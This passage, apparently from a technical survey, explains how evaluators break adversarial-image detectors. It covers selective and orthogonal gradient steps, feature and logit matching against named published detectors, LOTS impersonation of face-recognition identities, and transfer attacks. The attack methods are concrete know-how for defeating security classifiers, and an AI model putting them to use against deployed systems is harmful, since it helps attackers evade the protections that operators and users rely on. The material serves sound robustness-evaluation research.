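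The largest $\lambda$ that lowers both losses is $1/\cos^2\theta$ times the smallest, where $\theta$ is the angle between their gradients. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured this angle for the part of their detector that checks whether a network's earlier activations can be reconstructed from its last layer. On 1,000 images that already fooled the classifier, the gradients for misclassification and for lowering the reconstruction score had a median cosine of −0.762, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. At the median, the largest such $\lambda$ is only about 1.7 times the smallest.

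### Perturbation waste and imbalanced gradients

Bryniarski and colleagues call the typical failure of the weighted sum perturbation waste. Write the attacker's two conditions as $c_1(x')\le 0$ and $c_2(x')\le 0$. For a targeted attack, $c_1$ can be the highest competing logit minus the target's logit, and $c_2$ the detector's score minus its threshold. An image has perturbation waste if, for some margin $\alpha>0$,

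$$c_1(x') < -\alpha < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad c_2(x') > 0$$

or the same with the conditions swapped. The search has spent budget on passing one test by a wide margin while the image still fails the other. Images A and C in the earlier weighted-sum example both have this problem.

A related problem, imbalanced gradients, can arise without any detector. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, use the term for cases where the gradient of one part of a loss dominates the others and sends the search in a poor direction. In their example, the attacker may move a single input value, starting at 0, by up to 2 either way. The attacker wants the wrong class's logit $z_2$ to exceed the correct one's, $z_1$, and so maximises $z_2-z_1$. At 0, $z_2$ grows toward −2, while $-z_1$ grows faster toward +2. The attack therefore ends at +2, where the classifier is still right, although following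 $z_2$ alone would have found the adversarial inputs near −2.

To fix this, they spent the first 20 of 100 steps on one logit alone, switching between the two logits from one restart to the next, and the other 80 steps on the full difference. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had 73% accuracy under PGD and 45% under the two-stage attack. For six of the 17 defended models they tested, the two-stage attack lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points beyond the best of four standard attacks. Sometimes the cause was as simple as training with softened labels, which raised an ordinary network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.9%. The two-stage attack still reduced it to 0%.

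Imbalance describes the direction of a step, while waste describes where the search ends up. If the detector's gradient is a hundred times larger than the classifier's and $\lambda=1$, the search follows the detector's gradient almost exclusively, which produces waste. Gradients of equal size can also produce waste if the weighted sum doesn't cap its terms.

### Selective steps

Selective gradient descent uses one gradient at a time:

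1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. If the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, take a step that lowers the classifier's loss for that label.
3. If it does, take a step that lowers the detector's score.
4. Clip the image back into the budget.
5. Repeat, saving every image that meets both conditions.

The fifth step matters because the published rule checks only the label. Once the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, the search keeps lowering the detector's score even below the threshold, and one of those updates may flip the label back. An evaluator who looks only at the final image could miss an earlier success. Continuing past the threshold is still useful because an image with a very low score will also pass a stricter detector.

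Using one gradient at a time removes the problem of their different sizes, but their directions still conflict. In the two-pixel example, suppose the label has just become $t$. A detector step of $-b=(3,-1)$ lowers the detector's score by 10 but raises the classifier's loss by 6, which may undo the label. Reversing that increase takes one and a half classifier steps, which raise the score by 9. After these two and a half steps, the score is lower by 1 and the classifier's loss is back where it was.

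### Orthogonal steps

Orthogonal gradient descent makes the same progress in one step. It follows the selective procedure but first removes from the chosen gradient its component along the other one. The classifier step moves against $d_f$ and the detector step against $d_g$:

$$d_f = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b, \qquad d_g = b - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

In the example, $d_f=(2,0)+0.6\,(-3,1)=(0.2,\,0.6)$. Moving against $d_f$ lowers the classifier's loss by 0.4 and leaves the detector's score unchanged. Moving against the detector direction, $d_g=(0,1)$, lowers the detector's score by 1 and leaves the classifier's loss unchanged. Up to a scale factor, these two directions are weighted sums with $\lambda$ at the two ends of the range above, 0.6 and 0.667. The attack amounts to using a weighted sum and recalculating $\lambda$ at every step.

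Bryniarski and colleagues print the classifier direction as $a-\mathrm{proj}_a\,b$, but their text says it is orthogonal to the detector's gradient, which is true only of $a-\mathrm{proj}_b\,a$, the $d_f$ above. In the usual notation, $\mathrm{proj}_a\,b$ is the part of $b$ that lies along $a$, so the printed direction is always parallel to $a$. In the example it would be $(2,0)-(-3,0)=(5,0)$, and moving against it would raise the detector's score by 15. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, reprint the subscripts in the same order. Anyone reimplementing the attack can check that the dot product of each step with the other gradient is zero, apart from rounding.

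PGD's sign operation also breaks the orthogonality. The signs of $(0.2, 0.6)$ are $(1,1)$, and moving against that vector raises the detector's score by 2. Dividing the direction by its length instead keeps it orthogonal and still prevents the tiny steps that weakened the attack by Yu and colleagues. Clipping can also change the direction once many pixels have reached the limit.

The projection has two other limits. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projection leaves nothing and the attack stops. If they agree, the projection discards progress that the plain step would make on both objectives. With $a=(2,0)$ and $b=(1,1)$, the plain classifier step lowers the loss by 4 and the score by 2, while the orthogonal step lowers the loss by 2 and leaves the score unchanged. An evaluator could reasonably apply the projection only when $a\cdot b$ is negative.

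### Results on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the two attacks on four published detectors, with random target labels. The table gives success rates at false positive rates of 5% (SR@5) and 50% (SR@50), in that order. The originally reported rates are for the smaller budget, and two of them are upper bounds.

| Detector | Originally reported | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.031 | Selective, 0.031 |
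|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% / 93% | 99.8% / 50.5% | 100% / 92% | 99.6% / 62.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | At most 13% | 37.4% / 16.3% | 83% / 44.1% | 100% / 71.8% | 100% / 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | At most 9% | 93.1% / 76.6% | 91.1% / 49.1% | 100% / 98.4% | 100% / 88.6% |
| Steganalysis (SPAM features) | 3% | 98.8% / 54% | Not run | 100% / 62% | Not run |

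SR@50 is measured with the detector set to reject half of all clean images, so a value near 50% means that attacked images score about the same as clean ones. The orthogonal attack's 93% on Honeypot means that the detector rated most attacked images as less suspicious than the median clean image.

The honeypot defence of Shan and colleagues deliberately trains weaknesses into the classifier. For each label, it plants small trigger patterns, made of 3 × 3 squares, that push an image toward that label. An attacker's gradient search should then find one of these weaknesses, and an image that exploits one produces recognisable activations. The detector compares an input's activations with the average for images that contain the trigger, and rejects the input if the two point in nearly the same direction. The comparison leaves out a random selection of neurons.

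A single-step attack that follows only the classifier's gradient cut accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated the results from clean images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994. The defense works if the attack is drawn toward the trigger. Adding the detector's gradient lets the search look for wrong answers that don't resemble the trigger. Bryniarski and colleagues converted the models to another software framework for the attack, so they sent the images to Shan and colleagues, who confirmed that they evaded the detector. The text by Bryniarski and colleagues gives a success rate above 99.9% even at a 50% FPR, but their results list 93% at a budget of 0.01 and 92% at 0.031. The lower rate at the larger budget also shows that the search wasn't perfect, since every image allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.031.

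**Dense Layer Analysis.** Sperl and colleagues train a second network on the activations of the classifier's dense (fully connected) layers, using both clean and attacked images. Their method descends from the inner-layer detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked it using the original code and trained models, and Sperl and colleagues confirmed the results.

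Tian and colleagues based the **Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector** on the assumption that adversarial images lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary, where a small shift of the boundary changes the label. They build a second classifier with the same structure but with a wavelet transform in front, which splits the image into coarse and fine detail and reweights them. The detector examines the differences between the two classifiers' predictions. As with feature squeezing, the attacker needs an image for which both classifiers give similar predictions. This attack also used the original code and trained models.

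Liu and colleagues use steganalysis to look for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels. Their SPAM features are based on the differences between adjacent pixels in eight directions. If a row contains the values 100, 101 and 103, the differences are −1 and −2. For each pair of differences from −3 to 3, the features record how often one follows the other. Since the method needs many pixel pairs, they used ImageNet, and the attack also used it.

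Counting has no useful gradient because a tiny change to a pixel usually changes no count, so Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth version. A difference $d$ that would round down to $x$ adds $d/x$ to the count for $x$, instead of 1. For example, a difference of 2.2 adds 1.1 to the count for 2, and a slightly larger difference adds slightly more. The printed formula divides by zero when $x=0$. Adding 4 to every difference and label, so that the labels run from 1 to 7, would avoid this.

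They also replaced the original detector, an ensemble of simple linear classifiers written for other software, with a three-layer network trained on SPAM features. The 98.8% is therefore better evidence about SPAM features than about the detector Liu and colleagues published. Bryniarski and colleagues didn't test a second, richer set of features from the same paper, which they expected to add little. They ran only the orthogonal attack because the detector processed only about one image per second.

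### Choosing between the attacks

Neither the selective nor the orthogonal attack is better against every detector. On Dense Layer Analysis at a budget of 0.01, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack 37.4%. On Honeypot and the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, the orthogonal attack was slightly better at an FPR of 5% and far better at 50%. The orthogonal attack may have done worse on Dense Layer Analysis because its steps rely on both functions being nearly linear over the length of the step, or because the projection discards progress wherever the gradients agree. An evaluator should run both attacks and combine the results image by image, as with different weights.

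Published comparisons don't always use each detector's worst result across attacks. Yun and colleagues list Dense Layer Analysis as keeping 62.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 and an FPR of 5%. That figure is 100% minus the orthogonal attack's success rate, and the selective attack had already reduced accuracy to 17%. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022) proposes a detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself. The paper compares this detector with four older ones under the orthogonal attack and leaves further results for the selective attack to an appendix. A new detector may look better or worse against these baseline results than it would against the baselines' worst results.

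A good weighted sum can also beat the orthogonal attack. At a budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, Yun and colleagues' detector kept 33.7% robust accuracy against the orthogonal attack. A PGD attack on a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score, with BPDA for the steps that block gradients, lowered this to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the weight. Yun and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The strongest on average was $\lambda=1$, but its result varied by about eight percentage points between runs. Taking the strongest attack on each image across all three weights would probably lower the accuracy further.

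This result is consistent with the measured conflict between the gradients. An attack can still succeed after a temporary rise in one quantity if the other falls enough, and a search that holds one quantity fixed may miss such routes. The switching attacks don't require tuning $\lambda$, but it is still unsafe to skip the weighted sum.

### Later attacks of this kind

Some later evaluations alternate without checking which condition still fails. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes a 20-step attack that uses the classifier's gradient on odd steps and the detector's on even steps. In the two-pixel example, one classifier step plus one detector step equals the summed step for $\lambda=1$, which raised the classifier's loss by 2. Fixed alternation is therefore close to a weighted sum with equal weights, and it can waste half of its steps on a condition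 the image already meets.

Lapid and colleagues use a different selective rule, which adds the two losses while both conditions fail and drops each loss once its condition holds. This avoids wasting effort on a condition that is already met, but the gradients can still cancel each other while both conditions fail. The team trained six detector networks on each of three datasets, and all had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD at a budget of 16/255. Under the selective and orthogonal attacks, the AUC fell to nearly 0 in almost every case, so the detectors rated the attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The main exception was one CIFAR-10 detector, which kept an AUC of about 0.6.

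They then retrained the detectors on images from the orthogonal attack. The average SR@5 on CIFAR-10 fell from about 84% to 1% for the orthogonal attack and from 85% to 2% for the selective one, and both fell to about 0% on the other two datasets. These figures are hard to accept as a measure of robustness because the attacks generally succeeded less often as Lapid and colleagues increased the budget, with SR@5 reaching 15% to 17% at some settings. A larger budget can't weaken the best possible attack, so the search must have missed adversarial images. The attacker's loss also levelled off at a high value after a few steps. Lapid and colleagues interpret this as resistance, but a detector whose gradients have become useless would produce the same curve.

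Others have applied this idea beyond detectors of adversarial images. *PAD* (2023) describes an orthogonal attack on malware detection, where the attacker changes a program's features and must keep a second model's score below a threshold. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds an orthogonal alignment step to an attack on several object detectors (models that locate objects in images) at once. It also reports a trade-off in choosing which models to attack, because their gradients need to differ enough to add variety but not so much that they conflict.

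Switching between losses can help even when the attacker has only a classifier to fool. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) combined cross-entropy with one or two logit-based losses in successive stages of one PGD run. Each combination reduced the classifiers' accuracy more than its component losses did alone. *MOS-Attack* (2025) optimises up to eight losses together without weights to tune, and its analysis of which losses help each other led to a version with three. An evaluator can also use several losses in the classifier step of a selective attack.

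Signals within a detector may also have conflicting gradients. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* reports that its two signals, whether altered copies of an image get the same label and whether their internal representations stay similar, often have opposing gradients. If the detector rejects an image when either signal is abnormal, the attacker has three conditions to meet. A selective attack extends easily, by optimizing for whichever condition fails. An orthogonal attack has to remove the part of the chosen gradient that lies in the plane of the other two. Subtracting the components along those two gradients one after the other works only if the two are orthogonal. For example, if the other gradients are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, the chosen gradient $(0,1,0)$ lies in their plane and should become zero, but subtracting its components in that order leaves $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which still affects the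 first condition.

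## Matching the internal features of a clean image

An attacker can copy the internal features of a clean image that already satisfies the classifier and every detector signal, rather than trying to satisfy them one at a time. For example, a truck photograph that the classifier labels "truck" and the detector accepts meets every condition except the perturbation budget, because it looks nothing like the attacker's cat picture. However, a change within the budget may be enough to make the cat picture's activations at some layer closely match those of the truck photograph. The changed cat picture is called a feature adversary, and the truck photograph is its guide image. The objective includes neither the classifier's loss nor the detector's score, so the attacker has no weight to tune between them and no conflict between their gradients.

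### The original attack

The method comes from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. Write $a_k(x)$ for the activations of layer $k$ on the source image $x$, and $u$ for the guide. The attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \;\|a_k(x')-a_k(u)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that accepts a lower and an upper limit for every variable. Most later attacks use PGD instead. The attacker runs the guide through the network once to store $a_k(u)$, uses PGD to reduce the squared distance between the current image's features and $a_k(u)$, and checks after each step whether the image fools both the real classifier and the real detector.

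Sabour and colleagues attacked 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures on CaffeNet with a budget of 10/255, matching FC7, the network's last hidden layer. No altered image kept the source's label, and 95% took the guide's label, although the objective contains no labels. On several other networks, 97% to 100% took the guide's label. On average, 54% of the images made for one network also fooled the others, but usually not into giving the guide's label, so the match does not carry over well to a network the attacker can't inspect.

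A detector that looks for odd activations could still catch a misclassified image, so Sabour and colleagues tested whether the copied activations looked odd. For 71% of the CaffeNet pairs, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours in FC7, and for 95% they shared at least two. They also fitted a Gaussian to the activations of images near the guide, and the altered image was about as likely under it as the guide's real neighbours were. Images altered only to get a wrong label did badly on the same kind of test. Density detectors such as the one by Feinman and colleagues rely on a similar measurement, so a good feature adversary should get past them without any penalty for low density.

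How closely the features match depends heavily on the layer. The table shows the remaining distance to the guide on CaffeNet as a fraction of the starting distance.

| Layer matched | Number of activations | Budget 5/255 | Budget 10/255 | Budget 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 (early) | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Norm2 (early) | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| FC7 (last hidden) | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

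The input has 154,587 values, so FC7 discards most of the information, which gives the attacker many ways to change pixels and reach a given set of activations. Layer size doesn't fully explain how easily a layer can be matched, since Norm2 has less than a quarter as many activations as Conv2 and is just as hard to match. Training doesn't fully explain it either, since the ratio for FC7 at 10/255 was also 0.12 on a version of CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights. This result led Sabour and colleagues to suspect that the architecture itself makes the attack possible.

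On handwritten digits and other low-resolution images, the attack sometimes needed a perturbation budget so large that traces of the guide image showed. On a CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, matching FC7 often failed, but matching the logits was easy.

### Copying any target: LOTS

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) proposed layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), which moves the activations toward any vector $t$ the attacker chooses, not only one taken from a single image. Each step computes the gradient of $\tfrac12\|t-a_k(x')\|^2$ and divides it by its largest entry, so the most affected pixel moves by one level out of 255. The attack stops when the activations are close enough to $t$ to fool the target system.

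Rozsa and colleagues tried LOTS on face recognition. Face recognition systems often store an average activation vector for each person and accept a new photograph if its activations are close enough to that average. With thresholds that let through one impostor in 1,000, the researchers could alter photographs of twelve people to pass as every one of about 2,600 identities. Attacks on the ordinary classifier built from the same network succeeded for about 98% of those identities. Comparing activations with a stored average made the system easier to attack because LOTS minimises the same distance that the system checks.

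LOTS sets no perturbation budget. Rozsa and colleagues limited it to 500 steps and measured how similar the images looked. An evaluator using it against a detector has to add the clipping step from PGD, or the result won't be evidence against a claim about a fixed budget.

### Other meanings of "feature-space attack"

Papers often call feature adversaries "feature-space attacks", but the phrase has two other common meanings. One, found in work on images, can be an attack that changes style features. The attacker encodes an image, alters the average and spread of its feature channels, which carry much of its colour and texture, and decodes the result into a new image. The pixels may change by far more than 8/255, so this attack belongs to a different threat model.

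In malware research, a "feature" is usually one of the input properties a classifier receives, such as whether a program requests a certain permission. The attacker edits these properties directly, as in the attack on malware detectors in *PAD*, and must still show that some working program has the edited properties. An image attacker can skip this step because the altered pixels are already a valid input. When a paper claims to resist feature-space attacks, the reader should check whether it tested edits to input properties or attacks that match a network's internal features.

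### Why a good match defeats a detector

Suppose the classifier and the detector both depend on the image only through its activations at layer $k$. The detector's score is then $g(x)=S(a_k(x))$ for some function $S$. If the altered image matched the guide's activations exactly, it would get the same label and the same detector score as the guide, so the detector would accept it if it accepts the guide.

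At an FPR of 5%, the detector accepts about 95% of possible guides, and a white-box attacker can run the detector on candidates beforehand and discard any it flags. Without this screening, even adversarial examples that perfectly matched their guides' features would be caught about 5% of the time, whereas perfect matches to screened guides would never be caught.

Real matches are not perfect, so the argument also needs the score to change slowly. Suppose that for any two sets of activations $v$ and $w$

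$$|S(v)-S(w)| \le K\,\|v-w\|_2$$

The smallest such $K$ is called the Lipschitz constant of $S$. If the remaining distance between the altered image and the guide is $r=\|a_k(x')-a_k(u)\|_2$, then

$$g(x') \le g(u) + K r$$

and the detector must accept $x'$ whenever $g(u)+Kr \le \varphi$. With a threshold of 5, a guide that scores 3 and $K=0.5$, every image within a distance of 4 from the guide's activations passes. The same reasoning covers the label. If no logit changes by more than $Lr$, the classifier gives the guide's label as long as the guide's top logit leads the next one by more than $2Lr$.

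This inequality explains why the attack works but seldom proves that it will. Lipschitz constants of deep networks tend to be enormous, and what matters in practice is how steep the score is near the guide. An attacker simply runs the detector on the altered image. The inequality is more useful for finding out why an attack failed, since each assumption behind it can break:

- **The detector uses pixels or earlier layers.** A match at the last hidden layer puts no limit on statistics of neighbouring pixels, such as the SPAM features from steganalysis.
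- **The detector runs the network on altered copies.** The activations of $x'$ may match the guide's while those of $x'$ plus noise do not.
- **The match is poor.** A ratio of 0.66, as at CaffeNet's early layers, leaves the image closer to where it began than to the guide's activations, or at best about as far from both.
- **The features barely move within the budget.** Adversarially trained networks have this property.

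### "The Odds are Odd"

The detector by Roth and colleagues checks how the gaps between logits change under random noise $\eta$. For a predicted label $y$ and another class $i$, Tramèr and colleagues split the average gain of $i$ on $y$ into two parts:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[Z(x+\eta)_i-Z(x+\eta)_y\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{Z(x)_y-Z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

The first part, $s_1$, is large if noise often makes the network prefer class $i$, so it measures instability. The second, $s_2$, is large if the network is very confident in $y$ on the image as submitted. The detector uses clean images to standardise $s_1 + s_2$ for each pair of classes, and rejects the input if the result exceeds a threshold for any $i$.

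Invented logits show how different attacks score. The attacker wants a cat picture labelled "truck", and the threshold on the sum is 4.

| Image | Truck and cat logits | Average logits under noise | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck photograph | 10, 2 | 9, 2 | −7 | 8 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=0$ | 6.1, 6 | 3, 8 | 5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| PGD | 40, 2 | 20, 12 | −8 | 38 | 30 |
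| PGD averaged over noise | 40, 2 | 34, 4 | −30 | 38 | 8 |
| Copied truck logits | 10, 2 | 8, 3 | −5 | 8 | 3 |

Only the adversarial image that copies a clean image's internal features passes the detector. Averaging PGD over noise makes the wrong label, truck, much more stable, but the attack still raises the truck logit to 40, and a logit that high can drop further when noise is added.

Roth and colleagues had tried an attack of the fourth kind. Their detector caught 99.1% of ordinary PGD images on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, while rejecting 0.2% of clean ones. When they averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies (EOT), detection fell to 71.4% at an FPR of 4.5%. They also tried backpropagating through the test itself, which was less effective, and concluded that the detector held up well against an attacker who knew about it. But one of their own measurements hinted at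 the problem, because adversarial images lay on average 0.37 from the nearest decision boundary and clean images 0.27. The attack was pushing images deeper into the wrong class than clean images usually sit in their own class.

Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a more modest goal. For each wrong class, they picked one clean image $u$ and ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 on

$$\|Z(x')-Z(u)\|_2^2$$

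This is logit matching, a feature adversary at the last layer before the probabilities. It brings $s_2$ to the level of a clean image but does not directly target $s_1$. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. The ten-source version takes more compute, and each source adds a chance of rejecting a clean image, so it needs looser thresholds to keep the same FPR.

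The rest of the fix was to apply EOT to the matching loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,\|Z(x'+\eta)-Z(u)\|_2^2$$

The attack still fooled the classifier every time, and detection fell to 0%, below the FPR. This suggests that noise changed the logits of the attacked images less than those of ordinary photographs. That would make sense, because the loss pulls the noisy logits toward the guide's noise-free logits. Roth and colleagues had failed with the same averaging technique, so the decisive change was the loss being averaged.

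Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found nearly the same attack. They averaged the logits of all validation images that the network assigned to a class, once without noise and once with it, instead of copying one guide. Their logit mimicry attack moves the clean logits of $x'$ toward the first average and the noisy logits toward the second. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network trained on the same clean and noisy logits. The table gives the share of attacks caught at an FPR of 5%, on a 56-layer residual network with CIFAR-10 images and a noise scale of 0.1.

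| Attack | Test by Roth and colleagues | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same, partly averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Hosseini and colleagues then trained the detector on mimicry images, and it caught 62.7% of them. A likely reason is that the logits of all images aimed at one class cluster around the same average, while those of real photographs are spread out. Copying many different guides should leave less of a pattern. Hosseini and colleagues instead added the detector's own loss to the mimicry loss, which reduced detection to 1.7%. They then alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it for 25 rounds. The final detector caught 83.1% of plain mimicry images but only 2.9% of images from a fresh attack on it. They concluded that logit statistics can't be used to detect adversarial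 examples. Their results support this well for ordinary networks like theirs, but they didn't test an adversarially trained one.

### Generative classifiers with a KL-divergence detector

Feature matching is also useful when a defence is too complicated to attack directly. Li and colleagues (2019) proposed a generative classifier, which estimates how well each class explains the input. For every class, one network turns the image into a probability distribution over hidden variables, and the classifier draws ten samples from it. Two more networks try to reconstruct the image and the label from each sample. The classifier scores each sample using four terms, two of them reconstruction errors, and combines the scores into the class's logit. The detector measures the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the final class probabilities and the average probabilities of training images in the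 predicted class, and rejects the input if the divergence is too large.

Even with a budget of 25/255 on CIFAR-10, ordinary attacks didn't bring the accuracy to zero, which is a sign that they were weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms, the error in reconstructing the label, varied much between classes. PGD on that term alone, with 100 samples instead of ten to reduce the randomness, brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of these adversarial images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

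Minimising the KL divergence directly was slow and failed. Matching the reconstructed label's logits to those of a clean image from another class succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images. For CIFAR-10, the defence processes the activations of an intermediate layer in VGG, a standard pretrained network, rather than the image itself. Tramèr and colleagues then tried the simpler attack of matching those activations to a clean image's, with a budget of 8/255, and fooled the classifier and detector together every time. The hidden variables, the random samples, the four terms and the KL test all come after that layer, so the attack needed no gradient through any of them.

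On MNIST, where the defence does not use VGG, each attacked image succeeded about 90% of the time. The failures may come from the classifier, which misclassifies the same unaltered digit in 5% to 10% of repeated runs. Another attack on MNIST raised the label error and stopped as soon as the image also passed the detector. It succeeded on every image when the random samples were fixed in advance.

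### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Feature matching does worse against a defence that uses every layer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, take an ordinary trained network and find, at each layer, the 75 training images whose activations are most similar to the input's. They then count how many of these neighbours, across all layers, do not have a given label $j$. Call that count $\alpha(x,j)$. A set of clean images kept out of training, the calibration set, shows which counts are normal:

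$$p_j(x) = \frac{\text{number of calibration images with a count of at least } \alpha(x,j)}{\text{number of calibration images}}$$

The method predicts the label with the highest $p_j$ and calls that value the input's credibility. Suppose a network has four layers, so an input has 300 neighbours. If 290 of them are sevens, the count for "7" is the remaining 10. If 225 of 750 calibration images have counts of 10 or more, the credibility is 0.3. A detector can reject inputs with low credibility.

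Papernot and McDaniel tested it with feature adversaries. For each source image, they chose as the guide the image from another class with the closest first-layer activations. They then perturbed the source to match those activations, expecting the later layers to match too. The attack changed the prediction for 19.6% of MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3 and for 70.0% of SVHN street-number images at a budget of 0.1. They saw this as encouraging because the successful images looked ambiguous or clearly showed the wrong digit. First-layer activations keep most of a picture's detail, so an image that matches the guide's activations tends to look like the guide.

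Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that the attacker doesn't need to copy a particular image, as long as most of the neighbours come from the wrong class. Their attack picks a group of training images from that class and pulls the input toward all of them at every layer. A smooth threshold means that moving the input even closer to an image that is already a neighbour adds almost nothing to the objective. On MNIST with a budget of 0.2, the method kept 88.9% accuracy under guide matching but only 17.4% under the new attack. Guide matching's low success rate on MNIST therefore came largely from requiring the input to match one particular image.

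The images that Sitawarin and Wagner made had an average credibility of 0.10, compared with 0.66 for clean digits, but a detector that set its threshold in most of that gap would reject too many clean images to be usable. If clean inputs resemble the calibration set, a threshold of $c$ rejects at most a share of about $c$ of them, and often close to that. The results in *AdvKnn* (2019), which proposes another attack on the method, are consistent with this. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 71.4% of its adversarial images and rejected 47.5% of clean ones. An FPR of about 5% would require a threshold near 0.05, which is below the average credibility of Sitawarin and Wagner's attacked images, though an average doesn't show how many individual images would pass.

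The best evidence for the detector comes from *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), which searched for attacks with high credibility on MNIST. Reaching a credibility of at least 0.275 required an average $L_2$ change of 3.39, and reaching the maximum of 1 required 4.03. The changes were plainly visible and made the digit resemble the target class. The paper concludes that credibility may be a good filter on MNIST, but notes that better guides or a better attack could overturn this. A detector with a 5% FPR would use a credibility threshold much lower than 0.275, so smaller changes would probably pass it. All three re-evaluations of credibility used MNIST, where classes are unusually far apart relative to the usual perturbation budgets.

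### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training teaches a network to give similar outputs for every image within the perturbation budget, so an attack can't change the logits much. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is hard to make such a network's logits match those of an image from another class. They expect logit matching to fail against the detector by Roth and colleagues if the underlying classifier is adversarially trained, but leave open how well the detector would work with such a classifier.

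Failing to match the guide image's logits is weak evidence about the detector. The attacker needs only a wrong label and an accepted score, and may get both long before the logits match. Roth and colleagues measured 87.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 55.2% under PGD for an adversarially trained wide residual network, so the attack could change the label on about a third of the images. A detector added to that network would have to catch those images, and an evaluator should attack them with a joint objective or selective steps. If only feature matching fails, the robustness may come entirely from the classifier.

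### Choosing the layer and the guide

The attacker should match the latest layer that still determines everything the classifier and detector compute. On CaffeNet, later layers were far easier to match, and matching an unnecessarily early one throws away budget on details that affect neither decision. What to match depends on what the detector uses:

| The detector uses | Match |
|---|---|
| Logits or probabilities of the image | The logits |
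| Activations of the last hidden layer | That layer, which also fixes the logits |
| Several layers | The earliest of them, or a sum of the distances at all of them |
| Predictions on noisy or blurred copies | The logits of the image and of its copies, averaged over any randomness |
| Pixel statistics | No layer is enough; handle the pixel statistic as a separate condition |

When the attacker sums distances over layers, one layer can dominate because its activations may be a hundred times larger than another's. Dividing each layer's distance by its value at the start of the attack prevents this. If the detector compares directions, as deep k-nearest neighbours does with cosine similarity, the attacker should normalise the activations before measuring distance.

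A guide has to be a clean, correctly classified image from a different class than the source, and the detector has to accept it. A low detector score is better than one just under the threshold because it leaves more room for an imperfect match. Papernot and McDaniel's rule of taking the nearest image from another class reduces the distance the attack has to cover, but that image may be an odd one, such as a 4 that looks like a 9, and may have a high detector score. Ranking candidates by distance and then removing those with high scores accounts for both distance and score.

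Running the attack with only one guide image is rarely a fair test of a detector. On CIFAR-10, using five guides for each of the nine wrong classes takes 45 runs per image, or 4,500 gradient steps at 100 steps per run. When every run fails on an image, the ratio of final to initial feature distance helps explain why. If the ratio stays near 1, the features hardly moved, and the attacker needs a different objective or an easier layer. If it falls close to 0 and the detector still rejects the image, the detector is using something that the matched layer doesn't determine.

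## Testing attackers who cannot see inside the detector

Feature matching needs the classifier's activations, and most joint objectives need the detector's gradients too. Many real attackers have access to neither. If a detector stops oblivious attacks but fails against white-box ones, testing it against attackers without this access shows how much secrecy helps the defender. These attackers can build a substitute for the system and attack that, or send the real system many queries and learn from its outputs.

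### Attacking a substitute

An adversarial image made for one network often fools another network trained for the same task, an effect called transfer. To measure it for detectors, Carlini and Wagner split the training data between the defender and the attacker, ran the white-box attack on a substitute model trained on the attacker's share, and counted how many of the images also beat the defender's system.

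If the classifier and detector are separate networks, the attacker has the real classifier but not the detector, so the test measures only the effect of hiding the detector. The extra-class defence by Grosse and colleagues is a single network, so the attacker can't see any of it. That case needs a baseline, and Carlini and Wagner got one by running the same transfer attack on an undefended network.

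| Detector | What the attacker lacked | Success | Average $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | The whole network | 98% | 5.3, against 5.1 with no defence |
| Network on inner layers | The detector | 84%, or 98% with more confident images | 28% larger for the 98% |
| Dropout uncertainty | The defender's network | 90%, or 98% with a larger change | 4.23 for the 98%, 15% above the white-box attack |
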